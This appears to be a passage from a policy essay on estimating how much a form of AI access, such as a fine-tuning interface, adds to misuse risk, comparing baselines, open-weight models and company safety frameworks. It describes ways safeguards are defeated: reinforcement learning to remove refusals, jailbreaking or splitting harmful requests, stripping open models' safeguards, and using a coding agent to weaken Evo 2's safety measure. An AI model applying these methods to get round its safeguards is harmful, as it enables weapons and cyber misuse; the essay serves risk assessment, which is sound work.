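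This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to make a serious attempt, and the few known cases cast doubt on that. Trained scientists worked on the weapons programmes of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the suspect in the anthrax case had decades of relevant experience. An expert's attack could also do far more damage.

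Those who prefer to measure help to experts also argue that developers who wait until novices succeed in tests would get their warning late. People who already know a field can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, so they may benefit from a new model long before beginners do. This argument supports testing experts early more than it supports the belief that they account for most of the harm. Experts may also have less to gain. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and suggest that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices. Still, even specialists have some room to improve. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%.

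Much of the disagreement about novices concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. If making a biological weapon depends on it, a model that only gives written advice can't do much for a novice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that language models can put into words what such projects need to succeed. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

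The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work, but not how many others tried and failed. He also succeeded without a language model, so his case raises the estimate of what novices can do unaided as well as what they might do with help. The poliovirus conversations test whether the advice is right, not whether a beginner can carry it out. Chan and colleagues reply with trials in which language models helped novices much more with digital tasks than with laboratory work. These trials seem to be the stronger evidence for now, at least for physical work, though ordinary volunteers may not include the rare person with exceptional patience. One of the three models, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so its advice belongs in the baseline.

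Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, make it harder to separate help to novices from help to experts. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026), published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an earlier view that chatbots helped novices and specialised biological models helped experts. An agent can now operate a specialised model for a novice or let an expert test many more designs.

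As a demonstration, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no previous experience in biology, used the agent Claude Code to weaken a safety measure in Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences. It took her a weekend and about $760, while Black, an expert, had spent several weeks on similar work. The modified model became better at predicting the sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on sequences held back for testing was smaller and not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues rate the danger as low because other public models already do better. They also caution that Lukosiute had access to training code that another group had published since Black's work, and that there was no control group to show how much the agent contributed. The published code may account for part of the time saved, which would be a small example of legitimate research making later attempts easier.

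On Zhang's scale, Lukosiute's spending would fall in the lowest of five tiers, and her skill with AI would be far above her knowledge of biology. A single label such as "novice" or "expert" would misdescribe her. Similarly, the approved researcher in the fine-tuning request may be an expert in AI who knows little about any weapon, while a thief may know a great deal about weapons and leave the programming to an agent. If the developer's estimate for stolen accounts is low because it assumes few thieves could run a fine-tuning job, the developer needs to recheck that assumption whenever coding agents improve.

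## The best available alternative as the point of comparison

A thief who fails to get into the researcher's account can still query the public version of the model, download an open-weight one or use a search engine. The fine-tuning interface adds only what it lets the thief do beyond the best of these alternatives, so the developer has to decide which alternatives to measure and how much effort to put into testing each.

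### Five candidate baselines

Suppose attackers of a certain type would succeed in 12% of attempts if they had the fine-tuning interface and everything else they could obtain. The table compares that figure with five baselines. All the numbers are invented.

| What the attacker has instead | Success rate | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: books and their own knowledge | 2% | 10 points |
| Internet search only | 3% | 9 points |
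| The developer's previous model, through filtered queries | 5% | 7 points |
| The same model without the interface | 7% | 5 points |
| The best open-weight model, which they fine-tune themselves | 11% | 1 point |

The interface looks dangerous in the first row and nearly harmless in the last, although the attackers and the interface are the same throughout. The third row combines the effects of improving the model and opening the interface. The fourth isolates the effect of the interface. A developer can easily run that comparison because it controls both versions, but the comparison leaves out what other companies offer.

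S, the set of everything an attacker can already use without the interface, includes both the filtered queries in the fourth row and the open model in the fifth. The attacker will pick whichever works better or combine them. If the combination succeeds 11.5% of the time, the uplift is half a point. If the best open model succeeded only 4% of the time, filtered queries would be the best alternative and the uplift would be close to 5 points.

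*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and might allow only the technology of 2023, so it covers the first two rows. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The developer's previous model fits neither type well, because it is a modern AI system but may not be the one most useful to an attacker. The paper also reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used.

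The developer needs a post-AI baseline to assess the researcher's request, because other models will still exist if it refuses. A pre-AI baseline measures how much AI as a whole has raised the risk. That figure also matters, especially to people who object that using post-AI baselines excuses a continuing rise in total risk. Trials with volunteers often use a pre-AI baseline by giving the control group only the internet, but it is getting harder to keep AI out of the control group because search engines now show AI-written answers.

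### Giving the alternative a fair test

Evaluators usually know their own model well and have spent weeks learning how to get the best out of it. They may give a rival's model an afternoon. A fair comparison gives the alternative the same elicitation effort as the model under study, limited to what the actor could manage. Otherwise, part of the measured difference comes from the effort:

measured uplift = real uplift + what the same effort would have added to the alternative

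Even a prompt can affect a model's test scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt the company had supplied. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, then reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests to check that it had set the model up properly.

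Further training can add much more. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that was better than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, in which a developer refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its release scores would have underestimated what a skilled team could do with it.

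Few attackers can train a model as well as Z.ai, however, so the rule limits the effort to what the actor could manage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four types of actor by what they could do with a downloaded model. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, and professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computers comparable to those of a developer's own team. If evaluators gave the open model a million dollars' worth of training and used the result as the baseline for ordinary users, they would set the baseline too high and miss how much a fine-tuning interface helps people who could not do such work themselves.

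A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The baseline for a beginner should therefore include "uncensored" models that others have already published, but not a specialised weapons model that nobody has released.

The best available alternative also depends on the attacker's hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research organisation's findings, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on consumer graphics cards match the best AI systems from a year or less earlier. An attacker who insists on using a home computer, perhaps to avoid leaving records with a cloud company, therefore has a weaker alternative than one who rents a server.

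Evaluators also have to decide what "the same effort" means when one model costs far more to run than another. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that a 100-million-token run of a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. A test that gives every model the same number of tokens misses this advantage. But the extra attempts help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than a closed model released seven months earlier. It seems best to give each model the actor's whole budget, in dollars and in days, and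 let the evaluators spend it as the actor would.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The closest published case to such a comparison is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), though it covers the release of a whole model, gpt-oss-120b, rather than a single interface. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and compared the result with models that people could already use.

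The first step was to remove the model's refusals. An extra round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities on general tests.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to browse the web while it worked on problems from public and internal biology datasets. In early tests, the model had trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to identify them.

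The open models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was a helpful-only version of o3, which represented the most an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into parts that each look safe. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals | Against o3 |
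|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | About level with Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| Errors in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Within the margin of error of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting of protocols that are not online | Significantly better than all three | Worse |
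| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About the same |

OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly expand what people could do in biology with open models but would not significantly advance the frontier. These results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The study's researchers acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the open rivals or give them the same tools, and so underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. If the measured difference is 4 points and the same fine-tuning would have added 3 points to DeepSeek's score, the real uplift is 1 point. If the fine-tuning would have added 6 points, DeepSeek would come out 2 points ahead, and an attacker who could do the fine-tuning would have no reason to switch to gpt-oss.

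This flaw exaggerates the added risk, so it makes OpenAI's conclusion that the risk was small more convincing. If the study had found a large added risk, the flaw would have been a serious problem, because nobody could have told how much of the difference came from the training. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, and their absence biases the result in the same direction, because including them could only have raised the baseline or left it unchanged.

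It is harder to tell whether other weaknesses made the estimate of added risk too high or too low. The training datasets were small and the tools were simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss, but better data and tools would presumably have helped the rival models too. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and a difference of a few points on such a test may correspond to a large difference in an attacker's chance of success or to none.

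The researchers trained gpt-oss for hacking on 264 challenges from security competitions and gave it a terminal and a browser. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3 on every test. Without hints, neither model completed any of the simulated attacks on a network. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

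The researchers explained the contrast with biology by noting that the gains there came mostly from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model had never refused in the hacking tests and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. This matters for the request for a fine-tuning interface, because if most of the gain from fine-tuning comes from removing refusals, an attacker may already be able to get it from an uncensored open model. The evidence comes from one model that had already been trained extensively, so the finding may not hold for others.

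### How far behind open models are

OpenAI's gpt-oss study used o3 to represent the best that attackers could get from a closed model, but this comparison was out of date within months. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, o3 scores 147.3 and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. In January 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, and in April it released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology specifically. Still, less than six months after the release of gpt-oss, anyone could download a model with about the general ability of o3.

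Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first public closed model that matched it. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

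The lag of open models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle" and estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the October 2026 lag in hacking at six to seven months.

| Ability | Source and date | Lag of the leading open model |
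|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, long simulated attacks | AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
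| Hacking, several tests combined | CAISI, July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Hacking, several tests combined | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These sources use different tests and methods, so small differences between rows mean little. AISI's two results differ in a more informative way. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. An open model may therefore be a good substitute for a closed one when an attacker needs help with one step, but a worse substitute when the attacker wants the model to run the whole operation. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models'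 performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

To estimate uplift, a developer needs the difference in success rates between its model and the best available alternative, rather than the lag in months, because the difference may be large even when the lag is short. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was nearly level with the leading closed models in mathematics and scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.9% for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview. The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into a working attack.

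CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards, such as classifiers, for these tests. The figures therefore show roughly what an attacker could gain by getting past those safeguards, and someone limited to filtered queries would gain less. CAISI did not remove the refusals trained into the models, which could make an open model look weaker than it would be for an attacker who removed them. This probably mattered little for exploit development, since GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check for refusals.

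Scores on public tests can also make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview 89.6% on a public software test, but 41.7% and 80.1% on a private test that CAISI built. A developer that relies on public scores may therefore set the baseline too high and understate what its own interface adds.

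The best open model overall may not be the best one for a particular attack. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model may still be useful to a hacker, but a developer estimating cyber risk should test it alongside GLM-5.3 rather than assume that the leader on a general index also leads in hacking. Few people could run a private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

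Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants that kind of attack would gain little from a closed model's interface unless it made the work cheaper or more reliable.

Much less evidence is available for biology. AISI cautions that its hacking results can't be used to judge other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. A developer worried about biological weapons would have to measure the gap itself.

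### Giving the estimate a date and an expiry

Because the best alternative keeps changing, an estimate of uplift holds only for a particular date. Suppose that in June attackers succeed 5% of the time with the best open model and 9% of the time with the developer's fine-tuning interface, so the uplift is 4 percentage points. In August another company publishes an open model that raises the attackers' success rate without the interface to 8%. The uplift falls to 1 point, although the developer has changed nothing. In September the developer puts a new model behind the same interface, which raises the success rate with the interface to 15% and the uplift to 7 points. A policy that still relied on the June estimate would have used a figure that was too high in August and too low in September.

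A new open model can also increase the closed model's uplift if the two work well together, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. The developer therefore can't assume that an old estimate overstates the current uplift.

A usable estimate would include the exact models in its baseline, how hard the evaluators tried with each, the date of the tests and an expiry date. Three months seems a reasonable limit at the current pace of model releases. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking when AISI tested it in the summer of 2026, but Z.ai announced its successor in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. A developer still using AISI's results as its baseline a year later would be comparing its interface with a model that few attackers would still choose.

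An estimate should expire early when another company publishes a stronger open model or someone releases an uncensored version of an existing one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* already asks developers to re-test after a material change in their own systems, and these outside changes should also prompt a re-test. Instead of repeating the whole study each time, the developer could run the new open model on the original tests, with the elicitation that the actor could manage, and redo the full estimate only if the result differs clearly from the old baseline. The re-test should include some tests in which attackers use the open and closed models together, because testing the open model alone would miss what the two can do in combination.

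For the fine-tuning request, the developer can set the access to expire when the risk estimate goes out of date. It might grant the researcher three months of access and renew it after checking the baseline again. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot limit access this way.

The moving baseline also changes how much harm the developer should expect over the life of a grant. Suppose the interface adds $3 million a year in expected harm today, the developer leaves the model behind it unchanged, and open models close the gap at a steady rate over six months. The added harm then averages $1.5 million a year for half a year, or $750,000 in total. Applying today's figure to a whole year would give $3 million, four times as much. But the lower figure is right only if open models catch up on time in the skill the attack requires. If Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data becomes common,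 open models may catch up more slowly in hacking than in general ability.

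## Whether risks already created by others should set the baseline

An estimate of added risk can be close to zero because another company has already released something dangerous. In the earlier invented figures, attackers succeed in 11% of attempts with the best open-weight model and in 12% with the fine-tuning interface, so refusing the researcher's request would prevent one success per 100 attempts. People disagree about whether such a small difference is a good reason to grant the request, since the company that published the open model may have excused its own release in the same way.

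The argument for comparing an affordance with rivals' models runs as follows:

1. The attacker can already use a rival's model that is about as useful for the attack.
2. Withholding the affordance therefore prevents little harm.
3. The restriction therefore buys little safety, so the developer should drop it if it costs much in research, time or money.

Whether an increase in the chance of successful misuse counts as "little" depends on the damage a success would do. If a success could kill thousands of people, an increase of even one percentage point would be large.

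### Companies that have adopted the argument

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, examined the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they handle severe risks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

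| Company | Clause in October 2025 | Date and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Rewritten in February 2026; version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Dates from April 2025; OpenAI reaffirmed the framework in May 2026 |
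| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps rivals' models as a factor |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if the threat scenario would not occur without it | Dates from February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | Dates from February 2025 |
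| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | Dates from February 2025 |

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed them.

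The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on marginal risk without disclosing it. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others have already created. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic can also be more cautious than the policy requires. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

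*Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the four conditions OpenAI attached to its clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework containing this clause "remains the foundation" of its approach.

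Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists rivals' capabilities and safeguards among the factors that determine whether a deployment is acceptable. Google reasons that its own deployment probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The passage doesn't include a promise like OpenAI's to remain more protective than the rival.

Meta's wording raises a different problem when two companies' models could each enable the same attack. Read literally, the test would find neither model critical, because removing just one would not prevent the attack. Shapley's example of two right gloves raised the same difficulty. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

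These clauses all concern whole models and their safeguards rather than a single form of access, but a developer could use the same reasoning to grant the fine-tuning request.

### Whether the rival's model is a real substitute

The first premise requires a developer to know what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably. Developers can find it hard to judge even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that use different methods or exaggerate performance. Some safeguards are confidential, and others don't show in the model's behaviour. A company that wants to relax its own rules also has a motive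 to overrate its rivals' models and underrate their safeguards.

The objection is much weaker when the rival model is open-weight. The developer can download that model, remove its refusals and run the same tests on it as on its own model. The developer doesn't need to know how good the original safeguards were, because an attacker can remove them too. This makes it much easier to check whether attackers can already do something with an open model than with a competitor's closed service.

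An equally capable model may not be an equal alternative in practice. Williams and colleagues point out that some attackers may not know about it, or may find it hard to switch, especially from a closed service to a model they have to run themselves. Suppose a developer opens its fine-tuning interface to everyone, and all attackers would succeed 12% of the time with it. If all of them could instead use an open model and succeed 11% of the time, the uplift from the interface would be 1 percentage point. But if only 60% of them know about the open model and can run it, and the rest succeed 3% of the time with a search engine, the average success rate without the interface is 7.8%, and the uplift is 4.2 points.

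This gap probably matters more for novices than for experts, and should shrink as news about a model spreads and companies offer to host it. A developer can include the gap in the estimate by asking what each type of actor would really use.

The rival's model may also complement the affordance instead of replacing it, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. If so, an attacker's existing access to that model is a reason for more caution, because it increases the uplift from the affordance.

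### Harms that add up and harms that do not

The second premise works best for misuse, where an attacker refused by one company can turn to another, and works badly for accidents. Suppose two chatbots have a million users each, and unsafe answers about mental health seriously harm one user in 100,000, or ten people per chatbot. If the second company had kept its safeguards, the ten people its chatbot harmed would have been safe, whatever the first company did. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

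In such cases the calculation is wrong, and a comparison with the baseline, done correctly, would still give the right answer. If two laboratories each have an independent 1% chance a year of accidentally releasing a dangerous virus, the chance of at least one release is 1.99%. The second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as it would if the first did not exist, so its marginal risk is small only if a 1% yearly chance of a release is small.

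When several companies release equivalent models, the risk they add together can be much smaller than the sum of what each would add alone. Suppose ten companies release equivalent models in the same week, and each model alone would raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 6%. An attacker who needs only one model still succeeds 6% of the time, so the ten releases together add one percentage point. Any one of the companies could truthfully report that it added nothing, because the other nine releases would have raised the chance to 6% without it. Critics of marginal risk sometimes sum the increments, so that ten companies each adding one point in a month raise the total by ten points. This is roughly right for independent accidents, and it is also right if each company's model improves on the last one or if attackers gain by combining the models.

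The sum can also overstate the effect of an extra developer when the risk is already very high. Suppose each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides what happens, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster with n developers is then:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The chance is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three. The third developer adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total.

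The calculation shows that marginal and total risk can differ, but it only weakly supports letting the third developer proceed. The third developer adds little risk because the first two have already made disaster likely. This effect nearly disappears when the risks are lower. With three independent chances of 1%, the third adds 0.98 points, almost the full 1 point. The calculation also treats the other developers' behaviour as fixed. An agreement that stopped all three would remove 89.28 points of risk, and a third developer may make such an agreement harder to reach. Dividing the total by Shapley's average would assign 29.76 points to each developer.

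A developer's responsibility also doesn't depend only on its marginal contribution. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

### How small increases accumulate

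The third premise treats each decision separately, but a series of acceptable decisions can add up to an unacceptable risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without modern AI, and every company allows itself to add up to 1 point to the risk from whatever is already available. If ten successive releases each add the full point, attackers succeed 12% of the time, although no company has broken its rule. A single company could also add 5 points without breaking the rule by splitting the increase across five releases.

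In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warn that relying on this comparison alone could let total risk grow exponentially. They are most concerned about open weights, which a company cannot recall. They argue that a company should not justify an open release by comparing it with the company's previous one.

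Measurement error makes creep harder to notice. If a test can't reliably detect differences smaller than 3 points, ten increases of 1 point may each appear as "no significant change". Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the upper end of the confidence interval, instead of the average, with the developer's limit. For example, an average uplift of 1 point with an interval from −1 to 3 would pass a 2-point limit on the average but fail on the upper end. Raman and colleagues would then call for a larger test.

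Safety standards can also fall quickly in a "race to the bottom", which Williams and colleagues describe as one company dropping its safeguards and several others following because their policies allow it. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival only partly limits this. If the rival blocks half of all harmful requests, companies that used to block 95% could all fall to 51% and still keep that promise. Preventing such a fall would depend on OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. But Williams and colleagues found that companies' frameworks don't explain how they would check whether such conditions are met.

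An estimate that holds rivals' behaviour fixed misses the risk they might add in response. If relaxing a safeguard adds 1 point of risk directly, and there is a 30% chance that other companies will respond by relaxing theirs, which would add 2 more, the expected increase is 1.6 points. Nobody has good data on how likely companies are to follow one another, so such a figure would be speculative, but leaving the effect out means assuming it is zero.

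Companies reply that a strict standard may do little good if only one developer holds to it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 does not account for later changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

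These replies are persuasive about what one company can achieve by itself, but they don't show that the resulting total risk is acceptable. They also depend on the company's research being worth more than the risk it adds, which its own staff are badly placed to judge. It is more reasonable to let the added risk relative to today's alternatives inform decisions about a particular form of access, and to let the total risk inform decisions that a government or several companies acting together could make.

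### A few vetted researchers or the whole public

Most of these objections were aimed at public releases, and some have little force against a grant to ten vetted researchers. Harms that grow with the number of users hardly arise. The grant also gives a rival a weaker excuse to relax its own public safeguards than a model that everyone can use would. Attackers who now use the best open model will keep using it, because the grant gives them nothing unless someone misuses, steals or leaks the access.

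The developer can also revoke the access. In such cases, Google allows itself to skip its full assessment of critical capabilities before a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. This seems reasonable when the testers can only send queries, but less so when they can fine-tune the model.

Limiting access to a small grant doesn't reduce the problem of combination, since a single thief can use the interface together with an open model. Awareness also remains a problem, because although an approved researcher probably knows every good alternative, someone who comes across a stolen login may not. For that person, the interface could add much more than the comparison with the best open model suggests.

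Creep can also happen inside one company. If it approves ten researchers each month and compares each group only with the arrangement already in place, it could end up with hundreds of accounts without ever deciding that hundreds were acceptable. Revoking access would reverse most of this, but any methods for defeating the safeguards that had already leaked would remain available.

### Reporting two baselines and capping the total

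*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which type of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could go further and publish risk estimates against both baselines. The table uses invented success rates to show how three successive reviews of an interface might look.

| Review | No modern AI | Best alternative | With the interface | Post-AI uplift | Pre-AI uplift |
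|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| July | 2% | 8% | 9% | 1 point | 7 points |
| Next January | 2% | 11% | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

A developer that published only the post-AI figure would report the same small increase three times while attackers' chance of success doubled. But a developer that refused to offer the interface because of the 10-point increase in the last row would prevent only 1 point of it. The larger figure is a reason to improve defences or seek common rules, and readers need both figures to see which part of the risk the developer can prevent.

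Fixing a reference date would make the pre-AI figure comparable from one review to the next. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, where it considers whether a model could replace rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. It gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". However, a comparison with a fixed date becomes harder to test each year, as fewer people work without newer AI. A developer could reuse the results of a trial conducted near the reference date, but would still have to adjust them for changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment.

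Another way to prevent creep is to allow no increase at all. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Applying it repeatedly can't raise the risk of each system. However, total risk from AI could still grow, because a new model joins those already in use, while a new train usually replaces an old one. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid nearly every useful affordance, since few add no risk at all.

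A cap on the cumulative increase is more practical. An industry-wide cap would need someone with the power to track the total and enforce the limit, which no single developer can do. Anthropic expects that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a weaker remedy, in which developers keep their standards at least as strict as those of other developers and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would help with verification, but the common standard could still become less strict.

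A developer can cap the risk it adds without waiting for anyone else. Suppose it decides that all the access it has granted since January may add no more than $1 million a year in expected harm, and each new grant adds $300,000. It can approve three grants, but a fourth would bring the total to $1.2 million, so it would have to refuse the fourth, add safeguards or withdraw an earlier grant. At each review, the developer should re-estimate the harm added by all these grants, given the outside tools available at that time. The total may fall as open models catch up. The developer should not count open-weight models that it published itself after January as outside tools, because it could then make room for more grants by raising the risk elsewhere.

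## What an attack costs in time, money and skill

A form of access can add risk without making a model more capable. If it lets attackers reach the same result in less time or for less money, more of them will succeed before giving up. Suppose two people each want 40 answers that a closed model would normally refuse to give. One is willing to work for five weeks and the other for ten. If getting past the safeguards makes the job take seven weeks, only the second person finishes. A fine-tuning interface that removes the refusals could cut the job to four weeks. Both people would then finish, although the answers would be no better than before.

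A change of access can greatly change what users get from the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted cyber defenders. With this setting, Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept exploits (demonstrations that an attacker could use a software flaw), compared with 2.4% without it. A determined user without Daybreak Blue could close some of that gap by working around the safeguards. The setting would mainly save that user effort, but someone who would otherwise have given up would get the exploit only with Daybreak Blue.

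### Measuring each kind of cost

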